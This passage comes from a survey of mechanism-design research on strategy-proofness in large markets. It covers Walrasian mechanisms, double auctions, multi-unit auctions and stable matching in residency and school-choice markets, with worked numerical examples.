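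A regular economy can still be close to a fragile one. Suppose the curve has moved down by 0.0001, the auctioneer chooses the equilibrium at 0.978, and one trader pretends to want half a unit more than she does. This raises excess demand per trader by 0.5/n. With fewer than 5,000 traders, the increase exceeds 0.0001, so the two lower equilibria disappear and the price jumps to about 3. With a million traders, the same lie moves the price by less than 0.0001. Every regular economy has a size beyond which the price no longer jumps, but this size depends on how close the economy is to a fragile one. Asymptotic strategy-proofness requires a single market size that works for all lists of reports, which regularity does not guarantee.

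Regularity doesn't make the equilibrium unique either. The economy with the lowered curve has three regular equilibria, and the auctioneer needs a rule for choosing among them. If the traders' demand for x gradually falls, the curve keeps moving down, and an auctioneer who starts with the highest equilibrium can follow it from 3 down to about 2.33. This equilibrium disappears when the curve has fallen by about 0.119, and the only one left is at about 0.33. The price has to jump at that point unless it jumped earlier.

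So no rule for choosing Walrasian prices can be continuous for all economies. Under the conditions above, an anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof mechanism in a continuum must be Walrasian, so it cannot be continuous for all economies either. Mas-Colell and Vives cite Champsaur and Laroque for this impossibility. A designer can at most confine the jumps to exceptional economies. Córdoba and Hammond show that a suitable selection rule is continuous on an open and dense set of economies. Such a set has members arbitrarily close to any given economy, and each member stays in the set after a small enough change.

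The difficulty disappears if every possible economy has just one Walrasian equilibrium. Mas-Colell and Vives apply this case to a cartel that wants to produce its monopoly output as cheaply as possible but doesn't know its members' costs. The cartel assigns every firm an equal share of the revenue and of the required output. It then asks the firms for their costs and reallocates production at the market-clearing price, with high-cost firms paying low-cost firms to produce for them. Because firms care only about monetary profit, the equilibrium is unique, and with a continuum of firms none can gain by misreporting its costs.

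### Exact strategy-proofness in finite markets

Instead of accepting a small gain from lying, a designer could look for a mechanism that is exactly strategy-proof at every market size and becomes efficient as the market grows. *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Barberà and Jackson, 1995) shows that no such mechanism exists if it must also be individually rational, anonymous and non-bossy, and must distribute exactly the goods that exist. A mechanism is non-bossy if a trader cannot change what others receive without changing what she receives herself. The only strategy-proof mechanisms that meet these conditions let people trade in proportions that the designer has fixed in advance.

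For example, suppose each of m traders owns one unit of x, each of m others owns two units of y, and all of them have the utility √(xy) from the earlier example. The market-clearing price is two units of y per unit of x, but the designer has fixed the rate at one for one. At that rate, each x-owner wants to sell half a unit of x, while each y-owner wants to buy a whole unit. The mechanism therefore limits each y-owner to half a unit of x. Nobody can gain by lying, since asking for more does not raise the limit, and a y-owner who asks for less than half a unit gets less than she wants.

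The x-owners end up with half a unit of each good, and the y-owners with half a unit of x and one and a half units of y. If an x-owner now gave a y-owner 0.1 units of x for 0.2 units of y, both would be better off. Trades like this remain possible however large m is. A mechanism could capture these gains by raising the rate in response to the shortage, but the y-owners would then have a reason to understate how much x they want.

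Adding more fixed proportions does not solve the problem. The number of proportions a mechanism can use grows with the number of traders, but so does the number of ways to divide the goods among them. Córdoba and Hammond explain that the allocations such a mechanism can reach therefore remain a negligible part of all feasible allocations, and that an efficient allocation is typically not close to any the mechanism can reach. Tierney (2021), in *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, obtains a similar class of mechanisms by assuming continuity, a limit on how much information traders can send, and a weaker version of non-bossiness.

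Fixed rates can still work well if the designer knows the right rate. Mas-Colell and Vives show this for two goods and a known distribution of types. If the designer fixes the rate at the Walrasian price and rations whichever side wants to trade more, the mechanism is strategy-proof and yields the Walrasian outcome in the continuum. But in practice the designer usually has to learn the price from the traders' reports.

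### Two groups that set each other's prices

Córdoba and Hammond respond to Barberà and Jackson by giving up anonymity and non-bossiness and accepting a small probability that someone can gain by lying. In their model, traders' types are drawn independently from a distribution the designer does not know.

1. The designer sets one trader aside as the balancing agent and divides the others into two groups of roughly equal size.
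2. From each group's reports, the designer calculates prices that would clear the market within that group.
3. Each group trades at the prices calculated from the other group's reports, with a small correction and a small fee. A trader's report therefore has no influence on the prices she faces.
4. The balancing agent receives whatever is left over and supplies whatever is missing. If she would rather keep her endowment, she can refuse, and then nobody trades at all.

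The first group's prices do not exactly clear the second group's market, because the two groups are different random samples. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the imbalance is of the order of 1/√n per trader, or √n in total. With a million traders, the balancing agent might have to supply about a thousand units of some good, more than any ordinary trader owns.

The correction and the fee prevent this by making each group leave a small surplus of every good. Changing prices alone could not create this surplus, because people spend the full value of their endowments, so a surplus of one good comes with a shortage of another. The fee collects the necessary wealth and is proportional to the square of the amount traded, which keeps demand smooth.

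For the outcome to approach the Walrasian one, the surplus per trader must tend to zero, but more slowly than the random error per trader. If the surplus is n^(−1/4) of each good per trader, a million traders each give up about 0.03 units of each good, or about 32,000 units in total, while the random imbalance is only about 1,000 units (ignoring constant and logarithmic factors). The balancing agent is therefore very likely to receive a surplus of every good. A faster decline brings the other traders closer to the Walrasian outcome but leaves a smaller margin of safety.

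A trader can profit from a lie only if the balancing agent would refuse when everyone is honest, and if that trader, by changing her own demand, can make the agent accept. Córdoba and Hammond prove that, for large n, the probability of a profitable lie is at most

δ / (n^(1/2) (ln n)^(3/2)),

where δ is a constant that depends on the distribution of types. Between 100 and 10,000 traders, this bound falls by about 96 per cent. Because δ is unknown, the formula does not tell a designer whether 10,000 traders are enough. The mechanism always balances and never leaves anybody worse off than with her endowment, and everybody except the balancing agent ends up close to her Walrasian bundle if n is large.

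The proof requires an economy in which the rule for choosing prices is continuous. In the fragile economy above, chance differences between the samples could put one group's prices near 1 and the other's above 3, and the groups' trades would then be far from balancing. The proof also requires diverse types. Traders' demands, and the way these demands respond to prices, must vary in every direction, so that the amount of one good a trader buys does not determine her trades in the others. Córdoba and Hammond show that both conditions are typical in the same sense that regular economies are.

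Their result differs from the 1976 theorem, under which lies may always be profitable but the gain shrinks as the market grows. In their result, most lists of reports leave no profitable lie, and the exceptions become rare as the market grows. Some exceptions remain even in large markets, so the mechanism need not be asymptotically strategy-proof.

Córdoba and Hammond also describe two versions that are strategy-proof without exception. In one, the balancing agent can still refuse, but the others trade anyway. The goods then occasionally fail to balance, and traders may misreport if they worry about how the designer will make up the shortage. In the other, the balancing agent must accept any outcome, which may leave her worse off than at the start or require her to supply goods she does not have. Córdoba and Hammond conjecture that no mechanism can avoid all of these problems and also approach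 the Walrasian outcome, even if anonymity and non-bossiness are not required.

Economists had for years discussed a simpler mechanism, in which the designer calculates separate prices for each trader from everyone else's reports and a balancing agent absorbs the resulting imbalance. This mechanism is also strategy-proof, but Córdoba and Hammond cite an example by Alexander Kovalenkov in which the total imbalance becomes arbitrarily large as the economy grows. Kovalenkov also showed that the imbalance per trader typically disappears, so a small tax on everyone's endowment could cover it.

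### Traders who need not be honest

A market may produce nearly competitive outcomes even if its participants misreport. Jackson and Manelli (1997), in *Approximately competitive equilibria in large finite economies*, assume little about what traders do. A trader may report any demand that does at least as well as the truth in some situations she finds plausible. Her beliefs may be wrong and may differ from those of other traders. Jackson and Manelli identify conditions under which all the market-clearing prices and allocations of the reported economy approach the competitive equilibria of the true economy as the market grows.

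The two-good economy with m traders on each side helps explain why such a result is possible. Suppose the only possibility an x-owner considers plausible is that everyone else is honest. She truly wants to keep half her x. Claiming to want a larger share does at least as well as the truth only if she exaggerates by no more than 1/(2m). With 100 traders on each side, she can justify any report between 0.5 and 0.505. If all the x-owners report the largest share they can justify and the y-owners are honest, the price rises from 1 to m/(m − 1), which is about 1.01 with 100 traders on each side and about 1.0001 with 10,000.

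This reasoning fails if traders find the pattern of reports in Thomson's damaging equilibria plausible. An x-owner who expects that pattern can justify keeping three quarters of her x in a market of any size. A result of this kind must therefore restrict traders' beliefs in some way, as in Jackson and Manelli's 1994 working paper.

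## Auctions with random private values, 1989 to 2006

The theorem of 1976 concerns one trader who lies while everybody else's reports stay fixed, and it gives no rate at which her gain disappears. In the 1980s auction theorists turned to a simpler market, in which people trade units of a single good for money, and asked what happens when everybody misreports at once. In their models each trader's value for a unit is a random draw. She knows her own value but only the distributions of the others' values. A strategy sets a bid for every value she might have. Strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if each trader's strategy is a best reply to the others', on average over the values the other traders might have. The gap between equilibrium bids and true values measures how much traders misreport in a market of a given size.

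### A market with m buyers and m sellers

In *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) study m sellers who own one unit each and m buyers who want one unit each. Buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks, all at the same time. The auctioneer ranks all 2m numbers from lowest to highest, and the (m + 1)-th is the price. Buyers who bid at least the price buy, and sellers who ask less than the price sell. If two buyers bid 0.6 and 0.9 and two sellers ask 0.2 and 0.4, the price is 0.6 and all four trade.

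Sellers have no reason to lie. A seller sells only if her ask is below the price, so her ask never sets the price she receives. But a buyer's bid can set the price she pays. The buyer who bid 0.6 could have bid just above 0.4 and still bought a unit.

Consider a buyer with value v who bids b. Among the other 2m − 1 numbers, let x be the m-th lowest and y the next one up. If b is below x, she does not buy. If b lies between x and y, she buys and pays her own bid. If b is above y, she buys and pays y. Now suppose she raises her bid by a tiny amount Δ. She wins a trade she would have missed, worth v − b to her, if x lies between b and b + Δ. The probability of this is g(b)Δ, where g is the density of x. But she pays Δ more if her bid was already setting the price, and that has some probability P(b). At her best bid the two effects cancel:

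(v − b) g(b) = P(b).

If the other traders are honest and all values come from one distribution with cumulative distribution function F and density f, this condition reduces to

v − b = F(b) / (m f(b)).

The m in the denominator comes from competition. As traders join, more of them have numbers close to a given buyer's, so the chance that a slightly lower bid makes her lose the trade grows relative to the chance that it lowers her price.

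With m traders on each side and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a buyer with value v does best to bid mv/(m + 1). A buyer with value 0.6 bids 0.4 if there are two traders on each side, 0.545 if there are ten and 0.594 if there are a hundred. Satterthwaite and Williams show that these bids also form an equilibrium, so in this case a buyer's best bid is the same whether the other buyers bid honestly or shade by this formula. With a hundred traders on each side and everyone else honest, a buyer with value 0.5 shades by about 0.005 and gains on average only about 0.00014 from doing so.

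For other distributions, the amount of shading may depend on how the other buyers shade, and there may be several equilibria. Satterthwaite and Williams get around this by ignoring part of the risk a buyer takes when she lowers her bid. She may fall below a seller's ask or below another buyer's bid. Leaving out the other buyers can only understate the risk, and the sellers' asks are known to be honest. This gives

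v − b ≤ P / (m f(b) K),

where f is now the density of sellers' values and K is the probability that a particular seller's ask, if it is at b, is the one the buyer has to beat. P and K are probabilities of nearly the same event, so their ratio stays bounded as m grows. Shading is therefore at most κ(v)/m for a buyer with value v, in every equilibrium in which all buyers use the same strategy. In the uniform case κ(v) can be v(2 − v)/(1 − v), which is 1.5 at a value of 0.5 but about 100 at a value of 0.99.

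The proof assumes that the densities of buyers' and sellers' values are continuous and positive everywhere between 0 and 1. It relies mainly on the positive density of sellers' values. Where few sellers have values near b, f(b) is small and the bound permits a lot of shading, because a buyer can lower her bid a long way before she is likely to lose a trade.

### Why the waste falls faster than the misreporting

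Shading loses gains from trade when a buyer values a unit more than some seller does but bids too little to get it. This can happen only to buyers whose values lie within about 1/m of the price. If values are well spread out, such buyers make up about 1/m of all buyers, and each misses a trade worth at most about 1/m. The share of possible gains lost is therefore of order 1/m².

*Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) proves that misreporting shrinks at the rate 1/m and inefficiency at the rate 1/m² in any equilibrium of a wider class of double auctions. In these auctions the price is a fixed weighted average of the m-th and (m + 1)-th numbers, so sellers can influence it too, and both sides misreport. Satterthwaite and Williams had conjectured the 1/m rate for this case in 1989.

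For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Satterthwaite and Williams compare their auction with two alternatives. One is the best possible mechanism for this distribution when traders' values are private. The other fixes the price at 0.5 in advance and rations the longer side of the market by lottery, which makes it strategy-proof.

| Traders on each side | Gains lost, buyer's-bid auction | Gains lost, best possible mechanism | Gains lost, fixed price |
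|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 14.6% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 12.6% |

With a dozen traders on each side, the auction in which buyers lie wastes about a seventieth as much of the gains from trade as the fixed price, under which nobody lies. The fixed price performs badly because the number of willing buyers rarely equals the number of willing sellers. The imbalance is of order √m, and the lottery is as likely to turn away a buyer with a value of 0.95 as one with a value of 0.55. The share of gains lost therefore falls only at the rate 1/√m. The last column of the table gives an idea of how much of the gains can be lost under Barberà and Jackson's fixed trading rates.

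The double auction is also hard to improve on when the designer doesn't know the distribution. Satterthwaite and Williams (2002), in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, judge each mechanism by how it performs in its least favourable environment at each market size. By this standard, no plausible mechanism reduces inefficiency to zero faster than the double auction.

### Bidders who want several units

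These results depend heavily on each trader wanting only one unit. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998) warn that most intuition about auctions of many units comes from models that assume this, and that dropping the assumption changes the results dramatically.

Suppose two units are for sale and the price of each is the highest losing bid. Under this rule, bidders who want only one unit bid honestly. One bidder values each unit at 0.9. Her only rival wants a single unit, and his value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If she bids 0.9 for both units, her expected surplus is 0.81. If she bids 0.9 for one unit and nothing for the other, each bidder gets a unit for free and her surplus is 0.9. She gains by giving up the second unit, even though she usually values it more than he does, because bidding for it raises the price of the first.

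Economists call this demand reduction. To see when it fades, let k units be for sale and let all the other bidders, of whom there are at least k, want one unit each, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Take a bidder who expects to win w units and considers her bid b for one more, which she values at v. If that bid sets the price, raising it makes all w units more expensive. Her first-order condition becomes

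v − b = w(1 − b)/(k − w).

If a second unit is worth 0.5 to her, she bids 0.4375 for it when ten units are for sale, 0.495 when there are a hundred and 0.4995 when there are a thousand. But if w is a tenth of the supply, the right-hand side is (1 − b)/9 at every k, so she bids 0.4375 for a next unit worth 0.5 however large the supply is.

Swinkels proved in 2001 that large uniform-price auctions come arbitrarily close to efficiency even if bidders want several units, draw their values from different distributions, and are uncertain about total demand and supply. His results apply to auctions in which every bidder demands a negligible part of the total, as Baisa and Burkett point out in *Large Auctions with a Large Bidder*. This condition matters because, by the formula above, bidders who buy a fixed share of the supply keep a fixed incentive to shade their bids. *Large Market Games with Near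 Optimal Efficiency* (2015) extends Swinkels's efficiency result to auctions of several different goods and weakens some of his assumptions.

### Paying one's own bid

Pay-as-bid auctions can be efficient even when bidders misreport their values. In the equilibrium of the earlier example, with 1,000 bidders, 500 units and evenly spread values, a bidder bids what she expects the 500th-highest of the other values to be, assuming that it is below her own. With a value of 0.8 she bids about 0.5, and with a value of 1 she bids barely more. Adding bidders doesn't bring these bids closer to the bidders' values, but a bidder with a higher value still bids slightly more, so the units go to the bidders who value them most.

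*Asymptotic Efficiency for Discriminatory Private Value Auctions* (Swinkels 1999) shows that the outcome becomes nearly efficient as the auction grows, even if bidders differ in their distributions and strategies, which can cause a bidder to lose to someone with a lower value. A bidder whose value is well above the usual cutoff would give up a large gain by losing, and she can make winning almost certain by bidding slightly more. The bidders who wrongly lose are therefore mostly those who had little to gain from winning.

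This argument depends on a predictable cutoff. Suppose the cutoff could be either 0.3 or 0.7. A bidder with value 0.8 who is sure it will be 0.3 bids a little over 0.3, while a bidder with value 0.75 who expects 0.7 bids a little over 0.7. If the cutoff is 0.7, the second bidder gets a unit and the first does not, even though the first values it more. With a uniform price, neither would need to guess, because a high bid costs nothing extra when the price turns out low.

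Jackson and Kremer (2006), in *The relevance of a choice of auction format in a competitive environment*, reach a less favourable conclusion than Swinkels about pay-as-bid auctions. They find that when the number of units grows in proportion to the number of bidders, all equilibria are efficient in the uniform-price auction and inefficient in the pay-as-bid auction. Both formats come close to efficiency, with about the same revenue, only when units are scarce relative to bidders.

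### Correlated values, gaps and atoms

Independent draws are a strong assumption. If one buyer values a house highly because the local economy is booming, other buyers probably do too. Cripps and Swinkels (2006), in *Efficiency of large double auctions*, replace independence with "a little independence". Roughly, some uncertainty about each trader's values must remain even after learning everyone else's. The paper also allows traders to have different value distributions, to own or want several units, and to turn up at random.

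Under this condition, and others that rule out gaps and atoms in the distribution of values as the market grows, all nontrivial equilibria become efficient. Inefficiency vanishes at the rate 1/n^(2−α) for any α > 0, where n measures the size of the market. This is almost as fast as the 1/m² rate in the simpler model. Nontrivial equilibria are those in which trade occurs. Equilibria without trade can exist in a market of any size, because if all buyers bid 0 and all sellers ask 1, no trader can gain by changing only her own bid or ask.

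The buyer's first-order condition helps explain what each requirement contributes. She bids below her value by P(b)/g(b), the probability that her bid b sets the price divided by the density at b of the number she has to beat.

**Independence.** Suppose all m buyers have the same value V and all m sellers have the same value C, with V and C drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each trader's value is well spread out when considered on its own. In the buyer's-bid auction, the lowest buyer's bid sets the price whenever it exceeds C. A buyer who undercuts the others with a bid of b earns V − b with probability b, so she does best to bid V/2. Bidding more than the others gains her nothing, because the lowest bid still sets the price. All buyers bidding V/2 is therefore an equilibrium at every market size, and buyers never bid more than this in any equilibrium where they share a common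 strategy. At least a quarter of the possible gains from trade are lost, as when one buyer faces one seller.

This pattern disappears when traders differ independently, because another trader's number then lies just below each buyer's bid. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2018), in *Price Discovery*, model each value as the sum of a component common to all traders and a personal component drawn independently. If the numbers of buyers and sellers both grow by a factor η, the ratio P(b)/g(b) is at most a constant divided by η, as long as the market has equilibria of the kind they study. Even great uncertainty about the common component does not slow this decline.

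Misreporting can persist in a large market if there is a gap between buyers' and sellers' values. Suppose m buyers have values between 0.8 and 1 and m sellers have values between 0 and 0.2, all drawn independently. Every price from 0.2 to 0.8 clears the market, so a buyer who lowers her bid from 0.8 to 0.2 cannot lose her trade, and g(b) in the first-order condition is zero throughout the gap. In equilibrium buyers bid no more than about 0.2, so each understates her value by at least about 0.6, however large m is. Nearly all the efficient trades may still take place, so this misreporting need not cause much waste.

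Random participation weakens this incentive. If the numbers of buyers and sellers vary independently, they are rarely equal in a large market, and the price usually falls among the values of one of the two groups. A buyer who bids 0.2 then either loses her unit to another buyer or would have paid a low price anyway.

A gap can also prevent equilibrium in a small market. Satterthwaite and colleagues give an example with three buyers and two sellers whose personal components cluster around two points, −1.25 and 1.25. Under the first-order conditions, each buyer would bid 0.93 below her value. But if the other buyers do so, a buyer does better by bidding 1.80 below hers, since she gets a much lower price and still often beats the numbers in the lower cluster. No equilibrium exists in which all buyers shade their bids by the same amount. Adding one buyer and one seller restores such an equilibrium,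 because the number a buyer has to beat is then more likely to lie in the middle.

An atom is a single value shared by a positive fraction of traders. Atoms matter for the 1/m² rate because it assumes that few traders have values close to the price. If a fixed share of buyers and a fixed share of sellers have values within 1/m of the price, on opposite sides, slight shading could prevent a fixed share of all trades. Each lost trade would be worth about 1/m, so the loss would fall like 1/m instead of 1/m².

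Traders may also care about what others know, for example when they buy an asset they might have to resell. Reny and Perry (2006), in *Toward a Strategic Foundation for Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, show that a large double auction typically still has an equilibrium close to price-taking if bids must lie on a sufficiently fine grid of prices. The hardest step in their proof is a form of continuity, showing that large finite markets have an equilibrium near that of a continuum market.

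### Many units and few bidders

An auction can sell many units to few bidders. Government debt auctions, for instance, may attract fewer than twenty. Each bidder then buys a substantial share of the supply, so the earlier results do not apply. But later work on uniform-price auctions found conditions under which a bidder still has almost no reason to lie.

The argument compares the auction with a Vickrey auction, which is strategy-proof and charges each bidder the value that the other bidders lose because of her purchases. Suppose each bidder's value for an additional unit declines towards some limit as she gets more units, and at least two bidders share the highest limit. When there are very many units, each unit that one of these bidders buys would be worth about that limit to the other. The uniform price is also close to the limit, so the two auctions charge almost the same. If bidders'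 valuations come from a finite list and approach their limits fast enough, the most a bidder can gain by lying tends to zero as units are added, even with only two bidders.

The gain from misreporting grows rather than vanishes when a bidder has no rival at the margin. Suppose one bidder values every additional unit at 10, while her only rival wins one unit and values each further unit at 5. Her own bids set the price at 10. If she reports a value of 8 for each additional unit, she still wins the same number and saves 2 on each.

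Values must also approach their limit quickly. Suppose 2k units are for sale to two bidders, who each value their first unit at 1, their second at 1/2, their third at 1/3 and so on. If both are honest, each gets k units at a price of about 1/k per unit and pays about 1 in total. If one divides all her stated values by 1.66, she gets about a quarter fewer units but pays only about 0.6. The units she gives up were worth about 0.29 to her, so she gains about 0.11. This gain does not shrink as k grows, because the number of units on which she saves grows as fast as her influence on the price per unit shrinks.

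## Stable matching in large labour and school markets, 1999 to 2018

Auction bidders gain from lying by moving a price. When hospitals hire new doctors through a clearinghouse, or a city assigns school seats, no price adjusts to balance the two sides, but participants can influence who applies where. Economists usually want such a market to produce a stable matching. A matching is stable if nobody would rather stay unmatched than keep her partner, and if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. Most clearinghouses that produce stable matchings have lasted, while many of the others have collapsed.

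In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published deferred acceptance, the standard method for finding a stable matching. Each doctor applies to her favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. The rejected doctors apply to their next choices, and a hospital may drop a doctor it kept earlier. The process stops when no rejected doctor has a hospital left to try. The result is stable because a doctor who prefers some hospital to her own has already applied there, and that hospital turned her away for doctors it likes better.

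### A false rejection that pays

Suppose three doctors and three hospitals with one position each have these preferences, from best to worst.

| Doctor | Ranks | Hospital | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City, Lake, Hill | City | Ben, Ana, Cleo |
| Ben | Lake, City, Hill | Lake | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| Cleo | City, Lake, Hill | Hill | Ana, Ben, Cleo |

If everyone is honest, Ana and Cleo apply to City, which keeps Ana, its second choice. Cleo then applies to Lake, which already has Ben and prefers him, so she ends up at Hill.

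If City falsely claims to prefer Cleo to Ana, it keeps Cleo and rejects Ana, who applies to Lake. Lake prefers Ana to Ben and drops him. Ben then applies to City, which takes him because he is its favourite and drops Cleo, who goes to Hill as before.

City gains only because the lie brings in a new application. If the set of applicants were fixed, City could do no better than keep the applicant it likes most. Lester Dubins and David Freedman, and independently Alvin Roth, proved in the early 1980s that honesty is always a best strategy for the side that applies, which here is the doctors.

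Roth also proved in 1982 that no mechanism that always selects a stable matching is strategy-proof for both sides. The example shows this. It has only two stable matchings, the honest outcome and the outcome of City's lie. If a mechanism selects the honest outcome, City can report that it will accept only Ben, and every stable matching for the new reports then matches it with Ben. If the mechanism selects the other matching, Ana can report that she will accept only City, and every stable matching then matches her with City.

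Roth (1984), in *Misrepresentation and Stability in the Marriage Problem*, shows that when the applying side is honest and the receiving side's lies form an equilibrium, the matching is still stable for the true preferences. Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings*, assume that participants lie no more than they need to, and find that every equilibrium gives the receiving side its best stable matching. In the example, that matching sends Ben to City and Ana to Lake. How much hospitals can gain from lying therefore depends on how much the stable matchings differ.

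### The US residency match

In the mid-1990s many American medical students suspected that the National Resident Matching Program, which fills about 20,000 hospital positions a year, favoured the hospitals. Its algorithm mostly had hospitals make the offers, and students were discussing how to game it. The programme's board commissioned a new algorithm in which applicants propose, and first used it in 1998. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes the design and estimates how many participants could have gained by lying about their preferences under either version.

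Some applicants were couples who wanted positions near each other, and a market with couples may have no stable matching. The theory therefore did not apply directly, so Roth and Peranson ran experiments on the lists that applicants and hospital training programmes had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Each year had between 20,000 and 25,000 applicants and more than 3,000 programmes.

In a simple market, an applicant who can gain from any lie when hospitals propose can also gain by ending her list above the position she would otherwise get. Testing every participant separately would have taken too much computing, so Roth and Peranson shortened all the lists on one side at once and noted who did better. They then restored the lists of everyone else and repeated the test until the group that did better stopped shrinking. The size of the final group is an upper bound on how many could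 gain by shortening only their own lists, since some members may have benefited from the others' shortened lists. Roth and Peranson used a similar procedure for programmes that might offer fewer positions than they had.

| Participants who could have gained, at most, per year | Old algorithm | Applicants propose |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants, by shortening their lists | 11–22 | 0–9 |
| Programmes, by shortening their lists | 12–23 | 18–36 |
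| Programmes, by offering fewer positions | 8–44 | 8–32 |

Only about one applicant in a thousand, and at most roughly one programme in a hundred, could have gained by misreporting preferences. But these figures came from submitted lists, which might already have included the profitable lies. Roth and Peranson therefore simulated markets in which they knew the true preferences, with equal numbers of applicants and single positions and completely random rankings.

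When every applicant ranked every position, the share of applicants with more than one stable partner rose as the market grew, to above 90 per cent with 1,000 on each side. When each applicant ranked only 15 positions, the share fell as the market grew, to below 0.1 per cent with more than 10,000 applicants. The simulations thus made it less likely that earlier manipulation explained the small numbers in the data. They also suggested that the number of interviews matters as much as the size of the market. Roth and Peranson conjectured that the share tends to zero as the market grows if the length of the lists stays fixed, but had no proof.

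### Where a chain of rejections ends

City's lie worked because Ana's rejection set off a chain of applications that came back to City. Suppose there is a fourth hospital, Shore, with an empty position, and Ana ranks it second. When City rejects her, she goes to Shore and the chain ends. Ben never leaves Lake, and City is left with Cleo, its last choice.

Immorlica and Mahdian (2005) use this idea to prove the conjecture in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*. In their model, n doctors apply to n hospitals with one position each. Each doctor lists k hospitals, drawn at random from a distribution that makes some hospitals more popular than others. Hospitals can rank the doctors in any way. The proof considers one hospital, g, after deferred acceptance has been run on honest reports.

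1. Hospital g rejects its doctor, who applies to the next hospital on her list.
2. If that hospital prefers her to the doctor it has, it drops that doctor, who applies further down his own list, and so on.
3. The chain ends if a doctor runs out of hospitals or reaches one with an empty position. Hospital g can gain only if somebody applies to g first.

Doctors draw their lists independently, so in the proof, each doctor can draw her next hospital only when she needs it. If X hospitals with empty positions are at least as popular as g, each of them is at least as likely as g to come up at every draw, so the chance that g comes up before any of them is at most 1/(X + 1). With 99 such hospitals, a false rejection leads to a new application to g with probability at most 1/100.

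Short lists guarantee that some positions stay empty. If all hospitals are equally popular and each doctor lists three, about 5 per cent of hospitals appear on nobody's list. Immorlica and Mahdian prove that when each doctor lists k equally popular hospitals, the expected number of hospitals with more than one stable partner is at most e^(k+1) + k², whatever the size of the market. For k = 3 that is about 64 hospitals, a negligible share of a market with 20,000. For k = 15 it is almost nine million, so the bound is useless for the residency match, where the evidence comes from the simulations and the data. In 1996, some 3,500 of the match's 22,600 positions stayed empty, which gave chains plenty of places to end.

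Hospitals usually hire several doctors, so they can hide positions as well as misstate their rankings, and they may gain from lying even if the market has only one stable matching. *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Kojima and Pathak, 2009) gives an example with two institutions and five candidates. Institution A has three places and ranks the candidates in order from 1 to 5. Institution B has one place and ranks candidate 3 first, then 2, then 1. Candidate 1 prefers B, and the other candidates prefer A. If everyone is honest, A gets candidates 2, 3 and 4. If A strikes candidate 3 off its list, she moves to B and displaces candidate 1, who goes to A, so A ends up with candidates 1, 2 and 4.

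Kojima and Pathak show that an institution can do at least as well by leaving some acceptable candidates off its list as by reordering the list or understating how many places it has. This leaves a manageable number of chains of rejections to follow, because they all start with candidates the institution would otherwise have had.

Their theorem again assumes that candidates' lists are drawn independently. It also assumes that the lists have a fixed length, that no institution has more than some fixed number of places, that the number of candidates grows at most in proportion to the number of institutions, and that every institution finds every candidate acceptable. Under these conditions, the expected share of institutions that can gain by lying when all others are honest tends to zero as the number of institutions grows. The result still holds if the lists lengthen, as long as they do so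 more slowly than the logarithm of the number of institutions.

The independence of the lists matters here because short lists alone do not remove the gain from misreporting. Suppose a country consists of isolated towns, each with a City, a Lake, a Hill and three doctors as in the first example. Every list has only three entries, but City and Lake can each gain by a false rejection in every town, so two thirds of all hospitals can gain however many towns there are. This is because each chain of rejections stays within its town, where there is no empty position to end it.

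### Few can gain, but is honesty an equilibrium?

Even if the share of colleges that can gain by misreporting shrinks to zero as the market grows, the same two colleges may still be able to gain in markets of every size. Kojima and Pathak describe a market with n colleges and n students in which each student's first draw is college 1 with probability 1/3, college 2 with probability 1/3, and otherwise one of the remaining colleges, all equally likely. College 1 likes student 2 best and student 1 next, and college 2 has the opposite order. With probability 1/36, however large n is, student 1 ranks college 1 first and college 2 second, while student 2 ranks them the other way round. Honest reports then give both colleges their second choice, but college 1 can get student 2 by rejecting all other students.

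The probability stays at 1/36 as n grows. Only two colleges have this opportunity, so their share of the market goes to zero, but honest reporting is not close to a best reply for either. Immorlica and Mahdian had concluded from their theorem that honest reporting by everyone is nearly an equilibrium, but this example refutes that inference. Thousands of colleges may have empty places, but so few students list any particular one of them that a chain usually reaches a famous college first.

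Kojima and Pathak call the missing condition sufficient thickness. It concerns colleges that are at least some fixed fraction as popular as the most popular college and that appear on fewer lists than they have places. The market is sufficiently thick if the expected number of such colleges grows without limit. This holds, for example, if the most popular college is never more than ten times as popular as the median one. In the counterexample, each famous college is n − 2 times as popular as any ordinary college.

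If a market is sufficiently thick and also meets the four earlier conditions, truthful reporting by all colleges is an approximate equilibrium. If utilities are bounded and the other colleges report truthfully, then for any ε > 0, no college in a large enough market can raise its expected utility by more than ε by misreporting. Colleges know the distribution of students' preference lists but must report before seeing the lists themselves.

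This falls short of asymptotic strategy-proofness, which would also require the gain to be small for every possible set of lists. A market of a million participants may contain an Ana, a Ben and a Cleo whose lists fit together as in the first example, and a City that knows this can exploit it. (Azevedo and Budish classify deferred acceptance as strategy-proof in the large, which likewise averages over the others' reports.)

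### Cutoffs and full support

School systems often have a few large schools and very many students, so the argument about thousands of small hospitals does not fit them. Azevedo and Leshno (2016), in *A Supply and Demand Framework for Two-Sided Matching Markets*, study a fixed number of schools and a continuum of students. Each school ranks students by a score, and a stable matching can be described by one cutoff score per school. Students attend their favourite school among those whose cutoffs they meet. No school has more students than seats, and any school with a positive cutoff is full. The cutoffs act like prices, and a student who cannot change them cannot gain by misreporting preferences.

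More than one set of cutoffs may clear the market. Suppose half the students prefer school A but score between 0.35 and 0.45 there and between 0.85 and 0.95 at school B. The other half prefer B, and their scores are reversed. Each school has seats for half the students. If both cutoffs are 0.3, everyone attends her favourite school. If both are 0.6, everyone attends the other school. Both matchings are stable, and so are many in between.

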